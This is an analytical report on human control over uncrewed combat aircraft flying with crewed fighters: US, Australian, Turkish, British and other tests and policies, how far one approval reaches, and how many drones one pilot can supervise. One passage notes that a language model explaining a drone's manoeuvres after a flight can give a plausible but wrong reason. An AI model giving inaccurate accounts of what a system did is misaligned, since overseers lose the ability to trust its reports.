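1. The pilot picks "patrol" on a tablet in the cockpit and marks the block on a map.
2. GRACE, a computing module in the F-22 with open software, takes the order from the tablet to the radio.
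3. The radio transmits it over a datalink called BANSHEE to a second radio in the drone. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) describes both radios as software-defined, which means that engineers can change how they handle signals by changing their programs.
4. The drone's mission autonomy turns the order into a plan. It chooses the route into the block, the height and speed, the pattern to fly, and when to switch on the radar.
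5. Flight autonomy moves the control surfaces and the throttle to follow that plan, within the limits that keep the aircraft safe.

The pilot has chosen a task and a place. The software decides everything in the fourth step, and the pilot learns what it decided by watching the drone. Some orders leave the software less to decide, such as Jobe's 2022 example, "fly formation off me", for which the pilot or planners would have set the distances beforehand. He said take-off, landing, routing and fuel planning were among the tasks software already did well.

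### From detection to launch

A missile launch uses the same connection, with an added approval step. According to Anduril's brief account of the July firing, quoted by Trevithick (2026) in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Lattice received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired as instructed. A track is a running estimate of an object's position and movement that software builds from repeated sensor readings. Official accounts describe some stages of an engagement in much more detail than others.

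- *Detection.* A sensor picks up an object and software starts a track. The track might come from the drone's own sensors, from the fighter or from another aircraft. Anduril's statement does not identify the source of the track in July.
- *Classification.* With a digital target, the testers settle in advance what the object is. Neither Anduril's statement nor the Air Force's release on the July test explains how a CCA would tell a bomber from an airliner, or how sure it would have to be.
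- *Presentation.* The pilot sees the track, probably with a label. Jobe expected "some sort of designation on a screen or a button" in the cockpit, but in 2022 the Air Force had not decided on an interface. The reports on the 2026 flights by Stassis, Singsit and Trevithick do not describe how the software orders the tracks or offers weapons to the pilot.
- *Authorisation.* Officials have said more about this than about any other stage.
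- *Launch.* The drone runs through the firing sequence and releases the missile. Both 2026 firings tested this, after earlier flights with inert weapons had checked the data link between aircraft and missile.

At the 2022 briefing, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a planner at Air Force headquarters, described how an airman might authorise a shot. DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* reports that he imagined the airman telling a drone "live, live, die". The drone would leave the first two potential targets alone and destroy the third. Kunkel promised that "a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane" would be part of any lethal attack.

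One merit of the scheme is that the airman gives a verdict on every track, including those to spare, so the drone never has to infer what silence means. But the three words take about a second to say, and an order given that quickly doesn't show whether the airman has thought about each aircraft. The software must also keep each verdict attached to the right aircraft. When two aircraft cross close together, tracking software can swap their labels, and "die" could then pass to an aircraft that the airman had spared. The condition of faithful execution would then fail even though the airman had judged correctly.

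Officials at the briefing were imprecise about the person's role. Jobe spoke of "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future" and then of a human "in or on the loop". A person on the loop can only veto, which is less than the consent Kunkel promised. But Jobe also described an airman picking out a particular track, communicating with the drone and having it engage, which fits Kunkel's promise better. He probably meant "in the loop", but he did not commit the Air Force to it.

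By 2026 the wording was firmer. During the February flights with inert missiles, officials stressed that a human kept authority over weapons release "throughout testing", as SOFX's *U.S. Air Force Releases First Image of YFQ-44A Fury* paraphrased them. The Air Force's July release, published on the US military's media service DVIDS as *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), did not limit this to testing. It calls human oversight a foundational principle and states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". It also says that the decision to release a weapon belongs "exclusively" to a human operator who keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", although the operator can do so only while the radio link works.

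In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's largest weapons programmes, said the tests showed that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This seems to contradict the promise a few lines earlier. The two statements can be reconciled in two ways, which give the pilot very different amounts of control.

On the narrow reading, the pilot approves an attack on one aircraft, and the drone then flies to a good firing position, readies the missile and launches it, all within limits the pilot has set. A modern fighter already does some of this for its own pilot. On the wide reading, the pilot sets parameters, such as an area, a type of target and a period of time, and the drone fires when something matches them. A spokesperson could still call the launch a human decision, because a human chose the parameters. US policy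 might treat the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon on the narrow reading and as an autonomous one on the wide reading.

The narrow reading is more likely because it fits the word "exclusively", Kunkel's promise of consent and Anduril's account of July, in which an operator told the aircraft to engage a track that the software already had. But the two sentences in the release fit either reading, and an air force could move from one to the other without changing what it tells the public.

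The release also refers to an "operator" rather than a pilot, and neither it nor Anduril's statement gives that person's location. In 2022, Jobe expected the decision to come from someone flying near the drone, "at least early on". An operator on the ground might have more time and better advice than a pilot in a fight, but would depend even more on what the software sends back.

### What one approval covers

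The July release also does not specify whether a person's "consent" covers one shot, one target or a group of targets. For example, if a drone with two missiles is tracking four aircraft that look hostile and its pilot presses "approve" once, that could authorise one missile, both missiles against one aircraft, or attacks on any of the four.

| The approval covers | The pilot has decided | The software still decides | How it can go wrong |
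|---|---|---|---|
| One shot | That one missile may go to one aircraft | The firing position and the exact moment | The missile misses, and the pilot has to approve a second one under pressure |
| One target | That one aircraft may be destroyed | Also how many missiles to fire, and when | The aircraft turns for home after the first miss, and the drone fires again under the old approval |
| A group | That all four may be attacked | Also which two to attack, and in what order | A fifth aircraft joins the formation, and the software counts it as part of the group |

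"Die" in Kunkel's phrase sounds like approval for a target, since the phrase names an aircraft but not the number of missiles. His other statement, that a person consents to weapons coming off the aircraft, sounds more like approval for each shot. A single approval for a group would be hard to reconcile with Article 36's demand that people control individual attacks, at least where the four aircraft might not all be what they appear to be.

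Requiring the pilot to approve every shot is not necessarily the best design. A pilot who has judged a bomber carefully gains nothing from judging it again four seconds later, and the repeated request distracts from the other tracks. Approving a target once could give the pilot as much control if the approval expired after a short time or as soon as the target changed course, so the expiry rule may matter as much as the approval itself.

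### What the software settles before the pilot decides

Jobe suggested thinking of a CCA as "just an extension of your weapons bay". The comparison is fair at the moment of consent, since in both cases the pilot permits the launch and a computer guides the missile. It is weaker for the minutes before launch. A pilot who fires from the fighter's own bay has flown to that position and chosen where to point the radar. With a drone, software may have made both choices, which affect what shots the pilot can approve.

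A drone's position affects what the pilot knows before authorising a shot. A drone that has found an unidentified aircraft can move closer for a better look or stay far away, where the other aircraft is less likely to notice it. If the engineers gave the drone's survival a high value in its planning software, it stays far away, and the pilot receives a track and a label but no picture. The pilot can still refuse to authorise a shot, or send the drone closer if there is time. But the pilot may not know that the software had a choice, and the longer the drone waits at a distance, the less time remains for a second look.

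The order in which the software lists tracks can determine which ones the pilot checks. Suppose four tracks appear, checking one properly takes eight seconds, and the pilot has 20 seconds. The pilot has time to check only the first two. If the software lists the nearest tracks first, a distant bomber may go unexamined. If it lists the most certain classifications first, the pilot spends the time confirming easy cases and never reaches the doubtful one, which may be an airliner. Although the software does not decide to attack anyone, two equally skilled pilots could approve different attacks because their lists were ordered differently.

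The options on the screen also affect the pilot's decision. If the screen shows only a missile ready to fire, the pilot has to think of alternatives unaided, such as following the aircraft, waiting, or jamming its radar. A menu that listed jamming next to the missile would give the pilot more of a choice than a single "approve" button. Jobe told reporters that a person might also have to approve some non-kinetic tools, a category that includes electronic and cyber attacks, because these could be "just as bad if things go wrong".

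The Air Force can reply that software also helps the pilot decide well. Jobe recalled his attacks on ground targets in Afghanistan and thought software could have reduced his workload by choosing the route and positioning the aircraft. A pilot who does not have to work out a flight path has more attention for the target, which strengthens the second condition of control. The same software may weaken the first condition, information, by narrowing what the pilot sees. Which effect is larger will depend on the interface. It would help if the pilot could re-sort the list, see which tracks the software had left out, and send the drone back for another look.

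Engineers could measure the ranking's influence in a simulator by giving several pilots the same set of aircraft, changing only the order of the list, and comparing the approvals. If the approvals changed with the order, the ranking would be partly determining what the pilots approved.

### Judging an unexpected turn

A pilot can watch where a drone flies and step in if it does something unexpected, as happened in the CCA trials. A test pilot who flew in them described the incident in *A Rulebook for Surprises: Commanding Autonomous Aircraft*, published on the defence website War on the Rocks, and Avi-Go's *US Air Force Urged to Develop Agent-Specific Manuals* summarises his account. On the autonomy software's first live flight on one of these aircraft, it had to hold a set height and speed and stay inside a boundary. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot sent it onto a pre-planned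 heading to avert a possible mid-air collision.

Control worked in this case because the task was simple enough for the pilot to see that the turn was wrong, he had a safe heading ready, and the aircraft followed his command. He argues that operators will often have the harder task of telling an intelligent adaptation from a malfunction. Older procedures were written for software that follows fixed rules, so they treat any unexpected behaviour as an error. But combat mission software is supposed to do things that its pilot did not spell out. A drone that leaves its patrol area may have misread the boundary or detected a missile.

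Let *p* be the probability that a drone's odd behaviour is a malfunction, *H* the harm from letting a malfunction continue, and *C* the harm from overriding a sound manoeuvre. The operator should override when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If a collision would be 20 times as harmful as a spoilt manoeuvre, the operator should step in whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so even a small suspicion justifies an override near other aircraft. If the drone may be dodging a missile, the operator should be more reluctant, because an override could lead to the drone's destruction and *C* is therefore much larger.

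An operator can see roughly how bad a collision would be. Estimating its probability, *p*, is harder, because it depends on the program flying the drone and how difficult the task is for that program. The test pilot therefore wants a manual for each software agent, the mission program that pilots the drone. The manual would rate tasks by their difficulty for the agent, express risk as a probability, and allow for how much the operator can attend to at once. It would apply to any aircraft the agent flies. The Air Force already has manuals for flight testing and for evacuating patients by air that apply across many types of aircraft.

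His case is strong because the reference architecture lets a team replace Hivemind with Lattice mid-flight, and an operator cannot learn from a YFQ-44A manual how the aircraft will behave after the switch. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing tactics for the drones, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the competing programs are neither the same nor completely equal. The test pilot also worries about timing, because Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for the CCAs and he expects their contents to become the default for later drones and for allies.

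Such a manual would be hard to keep current because the Air Force hopes to update its drones quickly. Jobe imagined specialists in a squadron reprogramming a drone's behaviour between the first flight of the morning and the first flight of the night. Major General Heather Pringle, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted to "code in the morning, fly in the afternoon", or to go even faster. After such a change, the manual's probabilities would describe the old program. The operator would need at least a note of what had changed and fresh test results for the tasks it affected. Without them, the pilot would answer for attacks by a program that the programmers understood but the pilot did not, which is the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about.

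Air Force leaders accept that operators have to understand the software. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, told the magazine's symposium audience that people must be able to "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs". Jensen would like pilots to debrief the software after each flight, as they debrief each other. A large language model would explain what the autonomy did at a certain time and place, and why, but this capability is still in development. It would be useful for training, but engineers would have to check its explanations against the drone's recorded data, because a language model can give a plausible but wrong reason for a turn. The explanations would also come after landing, too late to help a pilot decide whether to approve a shot.

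Pilots may also fail to ask about the most important errors. The test pilot noticed the bad turn because he knew which boundary the aircraft had to respect. But a list with the wrong track at the top looks the same as a correct one, so a pilot who approves the first entry may have no reason to ask about it in a debrief.

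## Teamed combat aircraft in Australia, Turkey, Europe and China

In late 2025, Australia and Turkey each used an uncrewed jet to shoot down a real target, nine days apart. The two manufacturers described the human role in those tests very differently. Both American prototypes fired their first missiles later, at digital targets. Britain has published more about human control than Australia or Turkey, but has not yet flown the aircraft its rules would govern.

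### Australia: approval from a radar aircraft

Boeing's Australian subsidiary builds the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, the first military aircraft designed in Australia in over half a century. On 8 December 2025, a Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 over the Woomera range in South Australia and destroyed a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet-powered target drone. The shot was part of a series of trials called Kareela 25-4, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

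Two crewed aircraft took part. One was an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar, from which operators at consoles watch the sky and direct other aircraft. The other was an F/A-18F Super Hornet, a two-seat fighter. Boeing (2025) gives the sequence:

1. The three aircraft took off from separate places.
2. An operator in the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, which covered its safety and oversight of the engagement.
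3. The Super Hornet joined the MQ-28 in combat formation, identified the target and tracked it. All three aircraft shared the targeting data.
4. The MQ-28 adjusted its position and received authorisation from the E-7A to engage.
5. It fired and destroyed the target.

Somebody aboard the E-7A therefore authorised the shot, probably the operator who had custody of the drone. The clearest statement on human authority comes from a company that wants to sell the aircraft. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the MQ-28 as a loyal wingman to the E-7A but does not mention the authorisation or the Super Hornet's part in the engagement.

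Boeing says in its announcement that a person authorised the shot, but also calls it an "autonomous weapon engagement". US policy classes a weapon that engages only targets selected by an operator as semi-autonomous, and the Woomera shot fits that description. Boeing presumably means that the drone flew itself and ran the firing sequence. The trade outlet Army Recognition (2025) wrote that the E-7A "supervised" the engagement, which suggests a person on the loop, whereas Boeing describes one in the loop.

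In the Australian arrangement, the operator who approves the shot sits in a radar aircraft well behind the fighting. The operator does not have to fly or dodge missiles, so the condition of time and attention is easier to meet than it would be for a fighter pilot. The E-7A's radar also gives the operator a wider view than a fighter has. The weak point is identification. Boeing credits the Super Hornet with identifying the target, so the person who approved the shot relied on another crew's judgement of what it was, much as the commander in Uruzgan relied on reports about the convoy.

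That dependence did no harm at Woomera, where everyone knew the target in advance. The test showed that a drone could receive a person's approval over a data link, fire a live missile and hit the right aircraft, but not whether the operator would notice a mistaken identification or how the drone would respond to a late refusal. Testers could find out by having the Super Hornet pass on a false identification in some runs without warning the E-7A crew.

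A day after the live-fire test, the Australian government announced about AUD1.4 billion (US$929 million) to make the MQ-28A "a fully operational warfighting asset" (Kadidal, 2025, *Australia announces new funding for MQ-28A after live-fire test*). Army Recognition reports that the money is for six Block 2 aircraft and one Block 3 prototype.

The aircraft may enter service before Australia has a published standard for the person who authorises it to fire. In an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, an officer argues that no public doctrine specifies what is required of a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike. The Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, follow a set of values and have proportionate controls, but it doesn't set out a procedure for applying those principles.

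In the article's scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to approve a target from an ally's model, which reports a confidence of 0.94. The commander has to ask the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" One remedy the article proposes is for the operator to read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and for the commander to acknowledge each item aloud before authorising the strike. This would give the commander better information but take several seconds. A targeting cell can usually spare that time, but an operator facing an incoming missile may not have it. Because the article is one officer's proposal, it is evidence of a gap in doctrine, not of how the air force will run the MQ-28.

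The author also wants a new legal review whenever engineers update or replace the model behind a recommendation. Australian policy provides for a review when the military acquires a system. Otherwise, a drone whose software changes every few months could fly under a legal approval that lawyers gave to earlier software.

### Turkey: a real target and an unnamed decision-maker

The Turkish company Baykar developed the Kızılelma, an uncrewed fighter, with its own money. Turkey intends it to fly beside crewed fighters such as the KAAN, which is still in development. Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025) adds that it is expected to operate from the navy's flagship, the *Anadolu*, and from an aircraft carrier under construction.

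On 29 November 2025, the fifth Kızılelma prototype shot down a jet-powered target drone near Sinop, on the Black Sea coast, with a Gökdoğan, a Turkish missile for targets beyond visual range. TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* noted that an early statement did not make clear whether the Kızılelma had found the target with its radar or its optical sensor. Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* reports that its Murad radar detected the target. The Kızılelma thus found its own target, a task the Super Hornet performed for the MQ-28, so the Turkish test demanded more of the uncrewed aircraft.

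It was a weaker test of teaming. An F-16 was flying, but The Aviationist (2025) describes it as a safety chase aircraft, which follows the aircraft being tested to watch for trouble. A second Baykar drone, an Akıncı, had the same job.

Ten days earlier, Baykar had tested crewed–uncrewed teaming with two F-16s. According to Turkish Minute, one flew in formation with the Kızılelma while the other acted as the target. Baykar (2025) announced that the drone had locked its radar onto the target F-16 and scored a direct hit in a simulated firing. The programme tested formation flying with a crewed fighter and a live shot on separate days, and has not publicly combined them in an engagement that the fighter's crew authorised.

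The summary of the November shot in Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) credits an aircraft, a radar and a missile but mentions no person. An operator at a ground station probably gave the order, because ground crews operate Baykar's other armed drones, but the test is not evidence of a rule requiring human approval. If Turkey has such a rule, it could easily show this by publishing the kind of sequence that Boeing did.

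### Britain: the aircraft on order

Britain is developing its next crewed fighter with Italy and Japan under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allocates £8.6 billion over four years to GCAP and £300 million to start a separate British programme of uncrewed jets, which the ministry named Storm Fighter in July. The minister Luke Pollard said in a speech quoted in Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"* (2026) that the drones would serve as a "guardian angel" and an "attack dog" for crewed fighters. According to Janes, the drones will fly first with the Typhoon and the F-35B and later with the GCAP fighter.

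The plan also puts £220 million into Project NYX, which is due to deliver up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030 to work with the Army's Apache helicopters. Britain would then be pairing Apaches with drones, as was done in Afghanistan, but software would do much more of the work.

Defence Secretary Wes Streeting gave the most specific description of the human role at the Farnborough air show, where he said he expected the jets to fly "five at a time and 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them". He expected them to cost a fifth as much as a Typhoon. He hoped to have a demonstrator flying in 2027, while one was due by 2030 under the investment plan.

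The distance matters for control. At 500 miles the target is far beyond the reach of the pilot's own radar, so everything the pilot knows about it comes from the drones or from other aircraft. The radio link is also near its limit. Two aircraft can exchange signals directly only if the curve of the Earth does not block the path. With heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in feet, the greatest distance in miles is roughly

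√(2*h*₁) + √(2*h*₂).

If both aircraft fly at 40,000 feet, a direct link can reach about 566 miles, so a link at 500 miles is just possible. If the drone drops to 5,000 feet to hide from a radar, the limit falls to about 383 miles, and a pilot 500 miles away needs a satellite or relay aircraft to approve anything. If that relay fails, a drone that must wait for approval is of little use as a weapon, so a force has a practical reason to authorise attacks in advance.

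A speaker quoted by FlightGlobal described the crewed GCAP fighter as the "quarterback" of such a formation. The same speaker thought that designers might one day replace the cockpit with another tonne of fuel, and that a group of four fighters might then have a pilot in only one. On that view, the pilot is there because AI cannot yet do the job. General Jobe gave a similar reason for keeping people in charge of American drones. Both reasons are a weak basis for a long-term commitment to human control, because they would no longer apply if AI became capable enough.

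### What "context-appropriate human involvement" permits

The British government's formula dates from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), in which the Ministry of Defence said that any weapon able to find, choose and attack targets needs "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry explained that this could mean a person supervising in real time, or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The second option does not require anyone to approve or even watch a shot.

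Suppose a Typhoon pilot sends a Storm Fighter into a block of airspace and instructs it to attack any bomber it finds there in the next 20 minutes. The US Air Force's statements about the CCA, read broadly, would cover such an instruction. Britain's Ministry of Defence could accept the instruction as human involvement under its published policy if the ministry judged the context suitable.

The ministry justifies this latitude by the need for speed. It gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. The example is strong, but the target is a missile with nobody aboard. The case for firing without approval is much weaker for a radar contact 500 miles ahead of a Typhoon, which may have a crew or be an airliner, and is seldom about to kill the person who has to decide. The policy leaves such distinctions to case-by-case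 judgement.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), issued as Joint Service Publication 936, turns the policy into instructions for staff. It describes British policy as "grounded in the importance of meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. A footnote adds that this involvement must always achieve meaningful human control over the operation and effects of an autonomous system. A pilot who taps "approve" without looking would not satisfy the directive, because that involvement does not produce control.

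The directive plainly covers teamed aircraft. Its examples of software within its scope include programs that allocate tasks among crewed and uncrewed forces, and "mission tactics engines". Several of its rules correspond to the conditions of control:

- *A responsible person.* Human responsibility must be clearly established, along with the means by which people exercise control at each stage of a system's life.
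- *Information.* Where AI advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of the same information and where those came from, to learn how much the AI influences the decision. For a Storm Fighter pilot, that might mean recording whether any sensor other than the drone's had seen the target.
- *Faithful execution.* Systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The rule on information is the most useful of these, because few other official texts address how much a recommendation influences the person who receives it. But the rule uses "should", and the directive reserves "must" for compulsory requirements, so a programme could skip the step and still comply.

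The ministry also declines to list which systems pass. It reasons that compliance depends on how engineers build and use a system, so later choices could decide whether a concept passes or fails. That is sensible for engineering, but it means outsiders cannot learn whether the 20-minute instruction to the Storm Fighter would be acceptable. The covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", since many of the tools needed to meet it are still in development.

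The policy may be loosening. In mid-2026, British defence officials were considering lifting a requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's summary of Financial Times reporting, *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". The armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that his own views fitted existing policy (*UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*). He had a point, because the 2022 text already let people exercise control through preset parameters, so officials could move a long way towards strikes without approval before they had to rewrite it.

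Anews' *UK minister* (2023) reports that James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, told the House of Commons that year that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. In a later parliamentary answer, Pollard repeated the commitment to context-appropriate human involvement, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. His ministry began reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026. In July he told Parliament that the government wanted "to ease the burden on industry", according to UK Defence Journal, which quotes his reply. Lighter rules on test flights need not affect who authorises a missile launch, and the reply does not connect the two.

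### France, Germany, Spain and China

France, Germany and Spain planned their Future Combat Air System around a crewed fighter, uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers, and a data network connecting them. The partners spent much of 2025 disputing who should lead work on the fighter. By the end of that year, no remote carrier had undergone a public missile test comparable to the one at Woomera.

French statements on lethal force are firmer in tone than British ones. In 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said that France refused to entrust a life-or-death decision to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond human control. Her ministry's ethics committee upheld that refusal in 2021, but accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. A remote carrier that attacks within preset limits could fit either category, depending on how much its commander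 has decided beforehand. JSP 936 is British policy and doesn't bind France, nor does it bind Italy or Japan, Britain's partners in the GCAP fighter.

Public evidence about China is even weaker. China displayed several types of uncrewed combat jet at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025, and it has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter. US analysts commonly infer that the second crew member will direct drones, which is plausible because one pilot has little attention to spare. But the extra seat is not evidence of whether the drones need permission to fire.

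Official Chinese texts are general. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapon systems to remain under human control but did not mention teamed aircraft. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it described lethal autonomous weapons as having several features, including that they operate without human intervention throughout a task and cannot be stopped. A drone that its crew could recall would not fit that description, even if it chose its own targets.

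Some US analysts go further and infer from Chinese officers' essays on "intelligentised" warfare that China would let machines decide once combat became too fast for people. The essays show that officers discuss the idea, but they are poor evidence of China's rules of engagement, for the same reason that the article on The Cove is poor evidence of Australia's.

### A shared promise with different contents

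| System | Status | Stated human role | Source of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-28A Ghost Bat (Australia) | Shot down a target drone in December 2025; funded for operational use | The E-7A authorised the engagement | Manufacturer: Boeing |
| Kızılelma (Turkey) | Shot down a target drone in November 2025 | None in the summary of the test | Manufacturer: Baykar |
| Storm Fighter (Britain) | Funded; no demonstrator flying yet | Typhoon pilots control the jets; human involvement may consist of preset parameters | Minister and policy: Streeting; UK Ministry of Defence |
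| Remote carriers (France, Germany, Spain) | Planned; no public missile test by the end of 2025 | France refuses fully autonomous lethal decisions | French minister, 2019 |
| Uncrewed jets (China) | On display in 2025 | Weapons in general to stay under human control | Position paper, 2021 |

The countries in the table do not share a doctrine that only humans may authorise lethal force. Australia is the only one with a public account of a person authorising a live shot, and that account describes one test. Britain has the most detailed rules, but they allow a person to act hours before the attack. The French and Chinese statements rule out an extreme case and leave most designs for a teamed aircraft open.

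Allied policies resemble each other partly because they share the word "appropriate". The United States requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, Britain requires "context-appropriate" involvement, and NATO's principles, as quoted on The Cove, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Each lets the user decide how much is enough, so two allies could accept the same wording and still disagree about whether the Storm Fighter may attack the next bomber it meets.

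That disagreement would matter in practice because allies intend to fight together and share equipment. The article on The Cove states that Australian commanders deployed with partners already work to the standard their partner has built into the targeting tool. With teamed aircraft, the partner's standard would apply to weapon launches as well as targeting recommendations. If an Australian operator in an E-7A took custody of another country's drone, the drone's software would determine whether one approval covered a single shot or a whole formation, whatever Australian policy required.

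## How many drones one person can supervise

The F-22 pilot who flew with a YFQ-44A in October 2026 directed one drone, and so did the E-7A operator at Woomera. Air forces want each pilot to direct several. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that past American proposals range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, though it is not entirely clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. Each extra drone takes up some of the pilot's time, so the ratio directly affects the second condition of control, time and attention.

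Researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively the *fan-out*. They first worked it out for ground robots.

### A formula for attention

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* estimates fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops attending to it. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to get it working well again, and the operator usually spends most of that time thinking.

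fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can patrol unattended for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 15 seconds, the pilot can deal with four other drones before returning to the first. The formula gives 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones.

Neglect time depends on a robot's surroundings as well as its software. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock. The more obstacles there are, the sooner it stops and needs help. Similarly, a drone that manages alone for ten minutes over an empty sea might need new orders every 30 seconds among enemy fighters. A pilot's fan-out is therefore likely to be lowest in the part of the mission where most lethal decisions arise.

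Five is also a maximum, because the five interventions fill the whole 75-second cycle and leave a fighter pilot no time for anything else, including flying the aircraft. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Keeping to that 70 per cent limit would reduce five drones to 3.5, even for an operator with no aircraft to fly.

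Cummings and Mitchell also corrected the formula. A drone that needs help doesn't always get it at once, so they added its waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits ten seconds per intervention, one person can supervise 60/25 + 1 = 3.4 drones, or three in practice.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To find out which matters more, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending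 on how much the software helped. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software, but the gap between the two kinds of waiting is large.

Later research disagrees on whether the original formula is too generous. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator believes it can. In the example, a pilot who trusts the drones for only 30 seconds will keep checking them early and can handle three instead of five. In their study, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematics and simulation to reach the opposite result, that the largest workable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate. It also finds that a good rule for which robot to serve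 first can improve the team's work. Both findings could be true, since a computer can follow such a rule more strictly than a pilot under fire. Waiting for the operator also does less harm in the simulation, where robots surveying an area lose some coverage, than in an air battle, where a drone may lose its target or be shot down.

### Experiments with aircrew

A formula based on time leaves out how well people judge what the drones propose. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, using a virtual-reality flight simulator and 40 military aircrew at the French air force academy. The aircrew flew low over hilly ground for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a cockpit display showed them a target, as if a drone had proposed it, along with a reference point and a sentence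 describing where one lay relative to the other. They had ten seconds to decide whether the sentence was correct.

Half the sentences were false, so guessing would have given a wrong answer about half the time. On the first flight, the aircrew took nearly eight seconds per answer and did no better than guessing. The group that later received training got 48 per cent wrong and the other group 51 per cent. The next day, after 45 minutes of practice on an ordinary computer, the trained group answered in six seconds and got 25 per cent wrong, while the untrained group still got 43 per cent wrong.

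The gain from such brief training is impressive, but trained aircrew still got one answer in four wrong when they faced a single question every minute and a half. The participants were young, with an average age of 24, and the task tested spatial reasoning, so these error rates are not estimates for missile approvals. But the first flight shows that a person can press a button deliberately and in good time without understanding the display. Asking the aircrew about their workload would not have exposed the problem, because both groups reported a similar fall in workload although only one had become much more accurate.

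Scielzo and Lin (2025), who work for the simulator maker CAE, tested a setup closer to the planned use of CCAs in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each directed four simulated CCAs against air defences, using a tablet in an F-16 cockpit. In some missions they also had to avoid hostile boats. Higher reported workload was associated with poorer target identification in only one of the four missions, and Scielzo and Lin suspect that the boats were not demanding enough. The missions were also slow for air combat, with five contacts to sort into targets and decoys in up to 15 minutes. Because everyone had four drones, the study can't show how a fifth would have affected performance.

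*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) reports an experiment at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich that varied the number of drones. Five military helicopter pilots assigned tasks to as many as seven simulated drones, without having to fly the helicopter. From time to time they had to look at a named drone on the map while cameras tracked their eyes. The median time to find it rose from 0.48 seconds with two drones to 0.80 seconds with three, and Shillig and colleagues conclude that awareness weakened above two. The evidence is thin, because the median was back to 0.54 seconds with four drones and none of the differences was statistically significant.

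The pilots' mistakes are more informative than their times. When they lost track of a drone, they commonly looked first at a different one, which tended to be one they had dealt with recently. On a map, this mistake delays the pilot by a fraction of a second, but a pilot who made it while authorising a shot could send the order to the wrong drone.

Civilian studies are more encouraging. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots wore headsets that displayed a miniature 3D model of the site and supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots stayed aware of the situation with five to ten drones, but mostly reacted to alerts when there were more than ten. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a study in which pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations.

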